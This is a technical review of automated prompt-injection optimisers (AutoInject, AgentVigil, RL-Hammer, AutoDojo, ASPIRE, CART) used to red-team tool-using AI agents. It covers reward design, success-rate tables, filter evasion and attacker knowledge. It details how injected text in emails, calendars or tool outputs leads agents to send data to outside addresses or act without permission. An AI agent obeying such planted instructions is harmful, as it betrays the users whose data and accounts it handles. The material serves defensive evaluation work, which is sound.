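The clearest differences between GCG and TAP come from one open model with about four billion parameters. Gemma3-4B has no TAP result, and on GPT-5 GCG could only reuse texts from other models. The 80 task pairs were hand-picked from a benchmark of more than 900. The agents had no added defences, so the results do not show how either port would perform against an agent with an injection filter or restricted permissions.

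One fault of AgentDojo is that it can understate an agent's utility under attack. In an example from *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), the user asks the agent to pay a bill, but the injected text replaces the bill's contents, so the agent cannot complete the task even if it ignores the attack. AgentDojo measures the attacker's success rate separately.

The ASR below 5% applies to the version of GPT-5 that Hofer and colleagues tested, with an attacker model of the same generation. GPT-5 was a leading model at the time, but OpenAI has since released stronger ones. Newer targets may resist these texts better, and newer attacker models may write more effective ones. GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini differed greatly as attackers, so the search is worth rerunning whenever the target or attacker model changes.

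## How can an optimiser search when it sees only success or failure?

TAP's port to AgentDojo could give partial credit because its judge read the agent's reply and tool calls. An attacker who can't see these learns only whether the injected action happened, so each candidate is scored as a success or a failure. Early in a search nearly every candidate fails, a problem called *sparse reward*.

### Why a group of failures teaches nothing

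AutoInject and several similar attacks train their attacker model with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which turns the reward `R_i` of each text in a group into an advantage:

`A_i = (R_i - mean) / std`

The mean and standard deviation are calculated from the rewards in the group. A positive advantage makes the model more likely to write that text again, and a negative one makes it less likely.

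Suppose the group has four texts and all of them fail. Every reward is 0, so the mean and standard deviation are also 0. The program has to add a small constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. Every numerator is 0, so all four advantages are 0 and the group provides no training signal for favouring one text over another.

Such groups are common. If one text in a hundred succeeds, the chance that a group of eight contains no success is about 92%. If one in a thousand succeeds, that chance rises above 99%, and a search of 260 queries has about a 23% chance of producing at least one success.

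Wen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025) ran into this problem while developing the RL-Hammer attack in *RL Is a Hammer and LLMs Are Nails*. Plain GRPO reached an attack success rate of about 60% against Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model. Its success rate stayed near zero against commercial models and models trained to resist injections, even after long training.

An attack can fail for reasons unrelated to its wording. If the agent can't carry out the attacker's goal, every candidate scores zero, however persuasive it is. *AutoDojo* left out AgentDojo's workspace environment because the agents completed neither the user's task nor the attacker's in 52.9% of that environment's cases.

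### AutoInject compares failures

Chen and colleagues argue that when two texts both fail, one is still closer to succeeding. AutoInject keeps the best text found so far and uses a feedback model, usually GPT-4o-mini, to judge whether each new text is more likely to work. The feedback model receives the attacker's goal, the user's task and both texts. After reasoning about them, it outputs 1 if the new text is better or 0 if not. AutoInject uses the probabilities of these two outputs to compute a comparison score anywhere between 0 and 1.

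The full reward combines this score with what happened in the environment:

`R = α × r_sec + β × r_util + γ × r_pref`

- `r_sec` is the security score, which is 1 if the agent carried out the attacker's goal.
- `r_util` is the utility score, which is 1 if the agent completed the user's task. An attacker who cannot observe this leaves it out.
- `r_pref` is the comparison score.
- `α` is 0.7 and `β` is 0.3. `γ` starts at 0.8 and falls in steps to 0.1 as the search uses up its budget.

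Suppose the same four failures have comparison scores of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 and equal utility scores. The comparison scores have a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of about 0.224, so the advantages are about -1.34, -0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. These differences give the attacker model a training signal even though all four attempts failed.

That direction is only as good as the feedback model's guess. GPT-4o-mini judges only the wording, with no information about what the agent did. Dividing by the standard deviation also removes any sign of how confident the guess was. Scores of 0.50, 0.51, 0.52 and 0.53 would produce the same four advantages as evenly spaced scores with much wider gaps. A feedback model that can hardly tell the texts apart therefore influences the attacker model as strongly as one that separates them clearly.

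A failed text can outrank a successful one only early in the search, because the weight `γ` later falls. While `γ` is 0.8, a failed text can score up to 1.1 if the agent completes the user's task and the feedback model strongly prefers the text, whereas a successful attack that disrupts the user's task may score as little as 0.7. After 30% of the budget, `γ` drops to 0.3, and no failure can score more than 0.6, which is less than any success scores.

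The attacker model, a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters, writes a suffix of up to 30 tokens, which the program appends to a hand-written injection. The search ends after 260 runs, or earlier if one text achieves both the attacker's goal and the user's task. All 260 runs take about an hour and a half on one Nvidia Titan RTX, mostly spent waiting for the target.

### What AutoInject achieved

Chen and colleagues compared AutoInject with six hand-written templates from AgentDojo and a random search. The random search had the same reward and query budget, but it randomly changed 30% of the tokens in the best suffix instead of training a model.

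| Target | Cases | Best template | Random search | AutoInject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 949 | 23.60% | 34.04% | 58.00% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 949 | 22.87% | 45.84% | 50.37% |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 949 | 20.48% | 45.03% | 47.97% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 949 | 8.01% | 34.04% | 39.62% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 144 | 5.69% | 7.64% | 12.59% |
| GPT-5-nano | 949 | 1.60% | 4.84% | 11.49% |
| Meta-SecAlign-70B | 32 | 3.12% | Not reported | 21.88% |

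The random search is a fairer baseline than the templates, because each template is one fixed text and AutoInject can try hundreds. On GPT-4.1-nano, the random search scored within three percentage points of AutoInject, so most of the gain over the templates came from repeated attempts guided by the reward. Training the attacker model mattered much more on Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5-nano.

The last row of the table is based on only 32 cases. The target, Meta-SecAlign-70B, is a large open model with a version of the SecAlign defence. Attacks succeeded in 7 of the 32 cases (21.88%), with a 95% confidence interval of 11% to 39%. Even so, the result shows that the model's near-perfect record against templates overstated its resistance.

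The suffix's contribution is hard to determine because the paper is inconsistent about the text that comes before it. In the main text, this is AgentDojo's direct instruction, which alone succeeded in 0.53% of cases on Gemini 2.5 Flash. In the appendix, it is a different template, in which the attacker poses as the user, and that template alone succeeded in 23.60%. The suffix therefore added either about 57 percentage points or about 34.

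Another odd result is that GPT-5-nano completed 90.20% of its users' tasks under attack and 80.41% without an attack. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the utility term in the reward, but their way of counting may explain part of it. If no attack on a case succeeds, they count the user's task as completed if the agent manages it in any of the attack attempts, of which there can be 260. The agent should complete more tasks this way than when it has a single chance without an attack.

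They also removed parts of AutoInject and reran it on the 144 banking cases:

| Version | ASR on GPT-4.1-nano | ASR on GPT-5-nano |
|---|---|---|
| Full AutoInject | 97.69% | 36.57% |
| Without comparison scores | 95.14% | 25.00% |
| Without training | 88.32% | 19.44% |
| Without either | 90.51% | 17.36% |

On the harder target, the comparison scores added about 12 percentage points when the attacker model was learning and only 2 when its weights were frozen. That fits the idea that the scores help mainly by guiding training. But the confidence intervals for 36.57% and 25.00% overlap, so the size of the benefit is uncertain. In the last row, an untrained small model that kept writing suffixes without comparison scores achieved nearly half of the full method's success rate on GPT-5-nano.

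### AgentVigil tests each text on many cases

An optimiser can also get more than two possible scores by trying the same text on many cases and counting the successes. *AGENTVIGIL* (Wang, Siu and colleagues, 2025) bases an attack on this idea. The attack borrows from fuzzing, which tests software by automatically generating many inputs and looking for ones that cause a fault.

AgentVigil starts from a collection of injection templates that its developers gathered from research papers and websites. Each template, or *seed*, has gaps for the user's task and the attacker's goal, so the program can use it on any case. Each round then has four steps:

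1. *Select.* The program picks a promising seed, or two if it is going to combine them.
2. *Mutate.* A helper model, GPT-4o-mini, shortens, expands or rephrases the seed, writes a similar one, or merges two.
3. *Score.* The program tries the new seed on a sample of cases. Its score is the share of cases in which it succeeds, plus a bonus for each case that no earlier seed had broken.
4. *Record.* The new seed joins the collection as a child of the seed or seeds it came from.

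If a seed succeeds in 3 of 20 cases and 2 of those are new, its score is 0.15 plus a constant times 0.10. The second term is a bonus that keeps a seed with few successes in the search if it works where the others fail.

To select seeds, AgentVigil uses a rule called UCB1, which comes from the theory of gambling on several slot machines with unknown odds:

`priority = score + C × √(log(total visits + 1) / visits)`

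A seed's visits are the number of times the program has tested its descendants, and `C` sets how strongly the program favours rarely tested seeds. Suppose `C` is 0.1 and there have been 10 visits in total. A seed with a score of 0.30 and nine visits has a priority of about 0.352. A seed with a score of 0.20 and one visit has a priority of about 0.355, so the program favours it despite its lower score.

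Wang and colleagues describe this as Monte Carlo tree search, a family of methods used in many game-playing programs. Their version is much simpler than most. After each test, it updates the visit counts of a seed's ancestors but not their scores, so a seed gets no credit when its descendants do well.

AgentVigil succeeded in 71% of 142 AgentDojo cases against an agent based on OpenAI's o3-mini, compared with 38% for AgentDojo's handwritten attacks. But its starting collection of texts had already reached 63% before any search. Ten rounds of search, each producing three new texts, added the other eight points, so about three quarters of the improvement came from better starting material. On 173 cases that the search had not used, the five best seeds reached 65%, compared with 34% for the handwritten attacks.

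In these figures, a case counts as broken if any of the selected texts works on it, so they are closer to Success@N than to the chance that one planted email succeeds. On Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the five seeds did worse than the handwritten attacks (3% against 12% on the original cases), though the search had never used that model for feedback.

The good starting collection also made the reward less sparse. When Wang and colleagues replaced it with AgentDojo's own templates, progress stopped after about four rounds. When they chose seeds at random instead of by score and priority, the search improved more slowly. They removed the scoring and selection rules together, so it is unclear which of the two mattered.

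### RL-Hammer adds an easier target

Wen and colleagues first trained their attacker model on an easy target, then moved it to a hard one, GPT-4o. This failed because the attacker model had adapted too closely to the easy target, and it still earned almost no reward when training continued on GPT-4o. But they noticed that partway through training on an easy model, the attacker model occasionally wrote texts that also worked on a more resistant one.

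RL-Hammer therefore trains on both targets from the start and sends each text to both. The reward is 1 if the text succeeds on both, `α` if it succeeds only on the robust target, `1 - α` if it succeeds only on the easy one, and 0 if it fails on both. This `α` is unrelated to AutoInject's. Setting it to 0.5 makes the reward equal to the share of targets broken.

Suppose all four texts in a group fail on the robust target but two succeed on the easy one. The rewards are 0.5, 0.5, 0 and 0, which give advantages of 1, 1, -1 and -1. The attacker model learns what works on the easy target, and some of that may eventually work on the robust one. If a text breaks both, it gets a reward of 1, which is higher than the rest.

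The signal can disappear again once every text breaks the easy target and none breaks the robust one, because all the rewards are then 0.5 and all the advantages are zero. The attacker model has to find a text that breaks the robust target before that happens, so adding a target of intermediate difficulty can help. To attack GPT-5, Wen and colleagues also trained the attacker model on GPT-5-mini, and it reached a 72% success rate. An attacker model trained with GPT-5-mini but not GPT-5 had a success rate of zero on GPT-5.

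RL-Hammer and AutoInject both replace the missing signal. RL-Hammer uses the actual behaviour of a different model, and AutoInject uses a language model's assessment of the text. Either substitute can mislead the search if it correlates poorly with what works on the real target.

Wen and colleagues required the attacker model to put its text between two markers, because otherwise it sometimes wrote without end. When they gave a separate reward for using the markers, the model learned to use them and neglected the attack, even though the extra reward was small. They ended up rewarding only attacks that succeeded and used the markers.

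They also removed a standard GRPO penalty that keeps the trained model close to its original version. Even with a coefficient of 0.01, the penalty led to clearly worse attacks. AutoInject keeps the penalty, with a coefficient of 1.0 for most targets. The two programs train for very different lengths of time, which may explain the choice, but the setting could still matter a lot to a tester who reimplements either one.

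The main results come from InjecAgent, a benchmark that gives the agent prepared tool outputs and only two tools, the one the user needs and the one the attacker wants. Each figure is based on 100 test cases.

| Target | Best baseline | RL-Hammer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 3% | 98% |
| Meta-SecAlign-8B | 21% | 98% |
| GPT-5-mini | 0% | 92% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5% | 92% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3% | 83% |
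| Claude 4 Sonnet | 0% | 77% |
| GPT-5 | 0% | 72% |

In Wen and colleagues' results, RL-Hammer scored below 80% on Claude 4 Sonnet and GPT-5, although they write that it achieved at least 80% on every target. It still far outperformed the baselines.

AgentDojo is harder because the agent can choose from all the tools in the environment. On this benchmark, RL-Hammer reached 51% on GPT-4o and 26% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, compared with 21% and 12% for the best template. Wen and colleagues also gave the agents the attacker's goals as user requests, and the agents carried out only 63% and 40% of them. RL-Hammer's success rates were therefore about four fifths and two thirds of the rates for direct requests. Few other studies report the direct-request rate, though it makes an ASR much easier to interpret.

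Training RL-Hammer takes many queries. With 310 training goals, 8 texts per goal and 40 passes through the data, its published set-up sends about 99,000 texts to the robust target. AutoInject would have to attack about 380 cases to send that many, even if it used its full budget on each one. Once trained, RL-Hammer can write an injection for a new goal without another search, though it often repeats the same pattern.

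### What the attacker has to see

The methods differ in what they observe, and in what else they require.

| Method | What it observes | What else it requires |
|---|---|---|
| GCG port | Gradients | The target's weights |
| TAP port | The agent's reply and tool calls | The tool schemas |
| AutoInject | Whether the injected action happened, and optionally whether the user's task succeeded | Up to 260 runs of the same user task |
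| AgentVigil | Whether the injected action happened in each case | Use of the agent on tasks like those of its real users |
| RL-Hammer | Whether the target made the right tool call with the right arguments | A weaker model, and about 99,000 queries in the published set-up |
| AutoDojo | How many cases succeeded | The document around the injection, and a strong model to write the texts |

Chen and colleagues criticise RL-Hammer for assuming too much access, because they understand the weaker model to be part of the target's environment. Wen and colleagues describe it as a separate target that receives the same texts. The weaker model they used is openly available, so an attacker could run it themselves. The number of queries RL-Hammer needs is a much bigger obstacle than access to the weaker model.

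Repeated access is a problem for AutoInject too. The user may ask the agent to read a planted email only once, but 260 attempts would require the user to repeat the request each time with a different email. In practice, the attacker needs a copy of the agent or their own account. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this and assume that the attacker can use the agent like any other customer. Chen and colleagues suggest preparing texts on substitute models and tasks when the attacker can't observe the real target.

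*AutoDojo* comes closest to a real outsider's position. Its attacker plants one text that many users' agents may read and counts the successes, without learning how many attempts failed or what the users had asked for. A language model reads a ranked list of earlier texts and their counts, suggests why some did better, and writes a new one. After six rounds, the attack success rate was 28.0% against a GPT-4o-mini agent protected by PIGuard, a filter that had blocked every standard AgentDojo injection. Doubling the rounds raised it only to 30.8%. PIGuard also blocked every standard injection when it protected DeepSeek-v4-Pro, a much newer model, but AutoDojo succeeded 8.2% of the time.

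A developer testing its own agent can see everything, but more information does not always help the search. When *AutoDojo* also gave its optimiser the reason for each failure and the filter's internal scores, the ASR fell from 28.0% to 23.4%. The optimiser concentrated on getting past the filter and wrote texts that no longer persuaded the agent. But telling the optimiser which user tasks had succeeded raised the ASR in the travel environment from 8.6% to 15.7%.

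A developer should probably use the extra access to measure progress toward the attacker's goal instead of passing every detail to the optimiser. For example, AutoInject's feedback model could compare two texts by what the agent did in response as well as by their wording, which would give it evidence about the target.

### Are ported jailbreak optimisers good enough?

Chen and colleagues think that ported jailbreak optimisers have had limited success because they search for agreement instead of a correct tool call. As evidence, they compare AutoInject's 42.5% on Qwen3-4B with 36.6% for the TAP port and 23.0% for the GCG port.

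The comparison with GCG supports them, and so do the results of Wen and colleagues. In their tests on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, GCG had a 32% success rate even with access to the weights, while a hand-written template reached 46% and RL-Hammer 100%.

The comparison with TAP is much weaker evidence. The 95% confidence intervals largely overlap, at about 27% to 47% for TAP and 32% to 53% for AutoInject. With GPT-5 as its attacker model, the TAP port reached 44.6%, slightly above AutoInject's 42.5%. The studies also count successes differently. AutoInject records one outcome for each pair, with 34 successes in 80, while TAP's figure is an average over 24 trials per pair. If AutoInject counts a pair as a success whenever any attempt in its search works, TAP's Success@4 would be the closer comparison.

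Other adapted methods also did well on small models. Chen and colleagues reimplemented the evolutionary search of Nasr and colleagues, which had been used on both jailbreaks and injections. It reached 40% on Qwen3-4B and 35% on Gemma3-4B, compared with 42.5% and 35% for AutoInject.

Their case is stronger on harder targets. On GPT-5-nano's banking cases, AutoInject reached 36.57% and the evolutionary search only 13.9%. To make the comparison equal, Chen and colleagues limited the search to 260 queries instead of 800, hid the agent's replies, and used a model with 1.5 billion parameters to write the mutations. Nasr and colleagues had used Gemini 2.5 Pro. The search did no better than the untrained version of AutoInject without comparison scores, which reached 17.36%. But the small model may have been unable to write useful mutations, so the test is weak evidence about evolutionary search with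 a capable model.

*AutoDojo* provides evidence for the other side. Its method descends from PAIR, a jailbreak optimiser, and trains no model. With equal numbers of target runs against an undefended GPT-4o-mini agent, it reached a 52.4% success rate, while the best of four other attacks, including AgentVigil, RL-Hammer and PISmith, reached 23.1%. That budget was lower than the two reinforcement-learning attacks normally use, and both did better against nearly every defence with their published budgets. AutoDojo also had an advantage because it started from RL-Hammer texts and revised them with a much stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro.

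The same training method can also serve both purposes: Wen and colleagues used RL-Hammer for jailbreaks too, and reported success rates of 99% on GPT-4o and 97% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. GCG's objective of making the model agree seems to have failed to carry over from jailbreaks, more than the idea of proposing texts, scoring them and revising the best. Hofer and colleagues chose only GCG to represent white-box attacks and only TAP to represent black-box attacks, so GCG's poor result should not count against TAP or similar methods.

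None of these studies compared AutoInject with TAP on a hard target using the same attacker model, number of queries and rule for counting successes. Until someone does, a tester porting a jailbreak optimiser has good reason to replace its score but little reason to discard the rest of the search.

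## What changes when the agent's structure, names and permissions are unknown?

In most of the experiments so far, the attacker had information that an outsider would lack. AgentDojo puts each injection in data that the agent will retrieve, and it stores the exact tool calls that would achieve the attacker's goal. A tester who applies an optimiser to an unfamiliar agent has to discover this information or work without it.

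### Structure, names and access scope

An agent's *structure* is where outside text enters it and which steps follow. Its *names* are those of the user, the model, the tools and their arguments. Its *access scope* is the data and actions that its permissions allow. A tester may know any one of these without knowing the others.

In Hofer and colleagues' formula, the agent's structure corresponds to the composition function `C`, which turns a planted email into part of the model's input. Names matter for the wanted output `y*`, because a correct tool call contains the tool's name and arguments. The formula does not include permissions. An attack can still fail after the model produces `y*`, because the surrounding software can refuse the call.

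In the networking-event example, the attacker's text sits in the event's description. If the calendar tool returns only titles and times, the agent never reads the text. If the text refers to a tool that does not exist, the agent may read it but be unable to act on it. If the agent is allowed to email only colleagues, it may try to write to the outside address and fail. The agent may also read the instruction and reject it. Only this last case shows that the model resists injections, but a checking function that looks only for the sent email scores all four as failed attacks.

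The log of a run usually shows which of these outcomes occurred. *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (2026) includes an automated attacker that starts with only a malicious goal and a program that checks whether the agent achieved it. After a failure, a judge model examines the injection and the agent's actions, and reports, for example, whether the agent never saw the text or explicitly rejected it. The attacker should move text the agent never saw and rewrite text it rejected. A score of zero doesn't distinguish these cases, so an optimiser that receives only that score may use its whole budget rewording text that no model has read.

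*GreyZone* (2026), which discusses automated red-teaming services, separates an attack's objective (the violation to cause), its surface (the interfaces or content within reach) and its payload (the text itself). The optimisers in the previous two sections search for a payload after someone has chosen the objective and the surface. On an unfamiliar agent, choosing the surface can be harder than finding the payload.

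### From full knowledge to almost none

Hofer and colleagues assume their attacker fully knows the agent's design, and they justify this by citing Kerckhoffs's principle, which says that a cipher should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. Similarly, an agent should stay safe even if outsiders know how it works. Documentation, former staff and the agent's own replies can reveal parts of the design, and the owner can't replace a design as easily as a password.

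Testers can also assume a less informed attacker. Each assumption answers a different question for the owner.

| What the attacker knows | Question it answers for the owner |
|---|---|
| The design, the user's exact task and the data the agent will find | Can any text make the agent do this in this situation? |
| The design, but not the user's task | Can one planted text work on whatever users happen to ask? |
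| Only the domain, such as "an email assistant" | Would an attack prepared on a similar agent work on this one? |
| Almost nothing, except that some agent may read the text | How exposed is the agent to text written for no agent in particular? |

The assumptions near the top are suited to deciding whether to release an agent, because they come closest to the worst case. They overstate the danger from a casual attacker, who will not have the tool schemas. The assumptions near the bottom better reflect everyday exposure, but a low attack success rate under them can create false confidence, because the rate may rise once someone publishes the agent's prompt.

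Real optimisers sometimes succeed more often with less information, although an ideal attacker could ignore whatever didn't help. Task-universal TAP, which was not given the user's task, broke about twice as many task pairs on GPT-5 as the version that was. An owner therefore can't treat the best-informed test as an upper limit on what less-informed attackers can do, and should run at least one test that assumes the attacker knows less.

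An attack that requires little knowledge of the agent can still require broad access to it. DTap's attacker needs little information to start, but it can plant text in user prompts, tool descriptions, the agent's skills and its environment. Few outsiders could reach all of those. A report that describes such a test as needing "only a goal" should also list the places where the attacker could write.

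### A wrong name costs more than a missing one

Debenedetti and colleagues tested how much an attacker gains from knowing the user's and the model's names. Their main attack template is written to look like a message from the user to the model and includes both names. They varied the names and measured how often the attack succeeded on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024.

| Names in the injection | ASR | Change |
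|---|---|---|
| Neither ("the model", "the user") | 45.8% | |
| Correct user only | 46.1% | +0.3 points |
| Correct model only | 44.8% | -1.0 |
| Both correct | 47.7% | +1.9 |
| Wrong user | 23.2% | -22.6 |
| Wrong model | 23.7% | -22.1 |

Correct names made almost no difference. The 95% confidence interval around the 47.7% figure is about ±3.9 percentage points, so the small gains and losses could be due to chance. A wrong name cut the success rate by about half, far more than that margin.

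An attacker who is unsure of the names does better to leave them out. If two correct names gain 1.9 points and a mistake loses about 22, guessing helps on average only when it is right more than about 92% of the time. Keeping the user's name secret gives the owner little protection, because an attacker can do nearly as well without it.

An injected message signed with the wrong user's name probably works less well because AgentDojo's default system prompt tells the agent who its user is, so the agent can detect the mismatch. GPT-4o may treat a message addressed to Claude as text meant for another system. Debenedetti and colleagues did not test these explanations.

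The result matters most to someone porting an attack, because a template copied from an earlier experiment may still contain the old target's name. That alone could make a new target look twice as robust as it is. But the measurement covers one template on one model, and handwritten templates of this kind have since lost most of their effect on some newer models, as Chen and colleagues found with GPT-5-nano, so a wrong name may no longer make a 22-point difference.

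### Why an injection can leave out the tool's name

Tool names are easier to do without because the agent's input already contains them. An injection can state a goal in ordinary words, as a user would, and leave the model to choose the right tool. Hofer and colleagues suggest that this partly explains why a single attack text can work across different tasks and environments.

Two published injections for the same task on Qwen3-4B both made the agent send an email to an outside address. GCG's text surrounds a plain request with apparently random tokens. The request gives the address, subject and message, but names no tool. TAP's text names the email tool and sets out its arguments. Naming the tool was evidently not essential, though one pair of examples isn't enough to tell whether it helps.

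The attacker still has to supply whatever the agent can't look up, such as the outside address. Details of the user's data can come from either the attacker or the agent. For example, an attacker who wants a particular file deleted can give its identifier, if they know it, or describe the file and rely on the agent to search for it. The search adds a step at which the agent can fail.

Leaving out tool names works only if the agent can see its tools. If the developer removes the email tool from the list before the agent reads any outside text, the model can't find it.

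### What the agent is allowed to do

An attack may fail because the agent cannot carry out the attacker's goal. AgentDojo can check for this by running each injection task on its own, as if the user had asked for it. If the agent fails even then, a failed injection with the same goal is only weak evidence that the agent resisted it.

Failing this check does not prove that the agent cannot achieve the goal. It may lack permission or skill, or it may refuse. In tests by Wen and colleagues, GPT-4o carried out only 63% of the attacker's goals when the user requested them directly. AgentDojo provides a sequence of tool calls that achieves each goal, so the other 37% probably reflect refusals and mistakes rather than missing permissions. An injection that disguises the goal might succeed even when the agent refuses an open request. An owner can test permissions separately by running the stored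 sequence of calls in a sandbox with the agent's credentials and no model.

Checking which attacker goals the agent's permissions allow changes how an owner should read a success rate. In an invented example, a company tests its agent once against each of 80 attacker goals, and 12 attacks succeed, a success rate of 15%. The company then finds that 20 of the goals need permissions the agent does not have. All 12 successes came from the other 60 goals, so the success rate among achievable goals is 20%.

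The 15% figure measures the whole system, permissions included, against this particular list of goals, so adding another 80 impossible goals would halve it to 7.5% without making the agent any safer. The 20% figure measures how often the agent complied when it was able to act, so it is the better guide to what would happen if the company widened the agent's permissions. If the 20 blocked goals became possible and the agent complied at the same rate, the company should expect about four more successes, for a total of 16 in 80.

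The company should report both figures and decide which goals to exclude before it runs the attacks. Otherwise a tester could raise the second figure by labelling the goals of failed attacks as impossible. The company should also count the runs in which the agent tried a forbidden action and the software stopped it. Neither percentage includes these runs, even though the injection successfully manipulated the model in each one.

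Permissions limit harm because they do not depend on the model's judgement. An agent that can read email but not send it can't forward a security code, however persuasive the injection. Debenedetti and colleagues tested a simple version of this idea, in which the model chooses the tools it needs for the user's task before seeing any outside data and can then use only those. Their strongest attack succeeded in roughly half the cases without a defence and in 7.5% with this filter.

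In 17% of AgentDojo's cases, the tools needed for the user's task are also enough for the attack. If all the attacks that succeed despite the filter came from these cases, the success rate among them would be about 44%, close to the rate without the filter. Debenedetti and colleagues do not report this breakdown, but the figures are consistent with the filter removing tools that attacks need while leaving the model about as easy to persuade as before.

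The filter also fails when the agent can't plan its tools in advance, for example because its next step depends on what a document says. In a long session, an attacker could inject an instruction to wait until the user assigns a task that unlocks the right tool. Some attacks need no extra tool. If a user asks for a hotel recommendation, one hotel's listing can include text meant to make the agent recommend that hotel. Narrow permissions don't prevent this, because the user asked the agent to recommend a hotel.

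### ASPIRE searches for the path before writing the text

Even an agent's builders may not know which routes through it are dangerous. They have a list of its tools, but no record of what happens when text from a calendar reaches the part of the agent that sends email. *ASPIRE* (He, Mitra and colleagues, 2026) describes a program for builders that looks for such routes. They can give it the agent's specification, tool interfaces and data sources, and let it attack a sandboxed copy.

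ASPIRE begins by reading this material without running any attack. It lists the places where outside text can appear, the tools that read from them and the tools that change something. It then joins them into a graph of possible paths:

`E → T_access → O → R_planner → A → S`

- `E` is an environment where an attacker could plant text, such as a calendar.
- `T_access` is the tool that reads it.
- `O` is what the agent then observes.
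- `R_planner` is the part of the agent that decides what to do.
- `A` is the tool that takes an action.
- `S` is the resulting change, such as a sent email.

Each link in the graph stores the results of earlier tests, which the program uses to decide what to try next. In an example from He and colleagues, the agent retrieved a planted calendar entry in all four tests and went on to send an email in two. A confirmation step blocked another route, and a branch leading to the agent's long-term memory remained untested.

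The central design choice is to separate the plan of a test from its wording. A plan, or *skeleton*, has three parts: a harmful consequence, a method of manipulation and an environment to plant text in. Two language-model "experts" propose skeletons. One looks for new consequences and untried routes, while the other revises skeletons that nearly worked and checks whether a known weakness also appears elsewhere. A different component writes the injected text and an ordinary user request that will lead the agent to read it. He and colleagues argue that without this separation the search tends to narrow to rewording one prompt.

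After each test, fixed rules check whether the consequence occurred, and a language model helps to identify whether a failed test stopped at retrieval, planning, the tool call or the final effect. A test counts as a success only if it satisfies the rules and the log links the injected text to the result. A run has eight rounds, with up to eight skeletons from each expert per round, for a maximum of 128 tests.

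He and colleagues tested ASPIRE in the environments of AgentDojo and AgentDyn, a newer benchmark with longer tasks such as managing code on GitHub. They built two versions of the target agent, both running on Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash. One reasons and acts in a single loop, and the other has a planner that passes steps to a separate executor.

| Model running ASPIRE | AgentDojo, single loop | AgentDojo, planner and executor | AgentDyn, single loop | AgentDyn, planner and executor |
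|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 52.4% | 54.1% | 37.8% | 44.6% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 26.5% | 24.7% | 42.3% | 32.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 25.9% | 15.9% | 24.8% | 22.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 23.9% | 23.8% | 32.1% | 28.3% |

Separating planning from execution gave no consistent protection. None of He and colleagues' three comparison methods (two published injection optimisers and a general-purpose attacking agent) exceeded a 0.7% success rate. One of the optimisers, VeriGrey, had reached 67.8% on a similar measure in their AgentDojo tests with the older Gemini 2.5 Flash.

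The gap between 52.4% and 0.7% does not measure how much better ASPIRE searches, because the methods solved different problems. The comparison methods used fixed user tasks, while ASPIRE wrote the user's request and the attack, and chose the harmful consequence. In one of its example requests, the user asks the agent to review a schedule and handle the follow-ups. This gives the agent some authority to act on whatever the calendar contains, so the attacker has less to overcome. Such requests are realistic, and an owner should want to know how the agent handles them, but a fair comparison of the search methods would give every method the same requests.

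ASPIRE's success rate also depends on how it allocates its tests. One expert deliberately returns to weaknesses the program has already found, which raises the share of successful tests. The rate does not estimate how often a planted text would succeed in normal use.

He and colleagues also removed parts of the program. Replacing the two experts with one general model lowered the rate on AgentDojo from 52.4% to 34.7%. Removing the graph lowered it to zero in all seven environments across the two benchmarks. If the version without a graph still wrote its own user requests, those requests alone can't explain ASPIRE's success. But an exact zero everywhere is surprising for a model that can still write injections, and may mean that the rest of the program can't form a valid test without the graph.

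The exploring expert alone found 81 distinct combinations of consequence, method and environment, with a 40.0% success rate. The other expert alone succeeded more often, at 45.5%, but found only 24 combinations. Together, the two experts found 96.

Some of these findings involve entry points a tester might not have listed. In one Slack test, the attacker's text was in the title of a channel that contained no messages. The agent took unverified email addresses from the title and invited outsiders to the workspace. A test that planted text only in message bodies would have missed this route.

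He and colleagues report in their introduction that ASPIRE covered 98.4% of tools, but that figure includes only tools that read outside content (60 of 61). ASPIRE reached 52 of the 90 tools that take actions (57.8%), and only 27 of 63 on AgentDyn. He and colleagues attribute the lower figure to actions that require a long series of earlier steps. An owner should treat the 38 action-taking tools it did not reach as unresolved, since failing to reach a tool does not show that it is safe.

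### CART builds scenarios from a list of tools

ASPIRE needs a detailed description of the agent. *CART* (Zhang, Lv and colleagues, 2026) describes a method, Closed-Loop Adaptive Red Teaming, that can start with much less. It has three roles: a Challenger model that creates tests, a Target and a Judge model. For tests of agents, the Challenger receives a short profile of the target, a list of tool names, a note of which tools return untrusted content, a risk category and a summary of earlier results.

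From this, the Challenger writes a scenario with a harmless-looking user task, an instruction hidden in one tool's output and a description of what unsafe behaviour would look like. The scenario can also include a misleading tool description, a malicious tool from an outside server, or text that appears only in a later round. The harness supplies simulated tools for files, email, web pages, databases and similar services, which return prepared results and record every call without touching any real system. Some calls automatically raise a flag, and a planted marker shows whether the agent followed the hidden instruction. If a flag goes up, the Judge has to record a failure, so a lenient judge can't overrule clear evidence.

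CART uses *Thompson sampling* to choose which category of risk to test after an initial scan. For each category, it draws a random number from a probability distribution that reflects the results so far, and it tests the category with the highest draw:

`θ_r ~ Beta(f_r + 1, n_r - f_r + 1)`

Here `n_r` is the number of tests in category `r` and `f_r` is the number that exposed a failure. Draws for an untested category average 0.5 and vary widely. After ten tests, the average falls to about 0.08 if none exposed a failure and rises to 0.75 if eight did. The program therefore tests weak categories often but still occasionally tests the others.

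Zhang and colleagues ran 3,200 rounds of CART on each of seven models, starting from cases in existing agent benchmarks. As a baseline, they sent the stored test prompts to the same models unchanged. The baseline exposed almost no failures, while CART exposed a substantial number in every model. The models also ranked differently than in text-only tests. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 looked more vulnerable as agents, so a model's record as a chatbot was a poor guide to its behaviour with tools.

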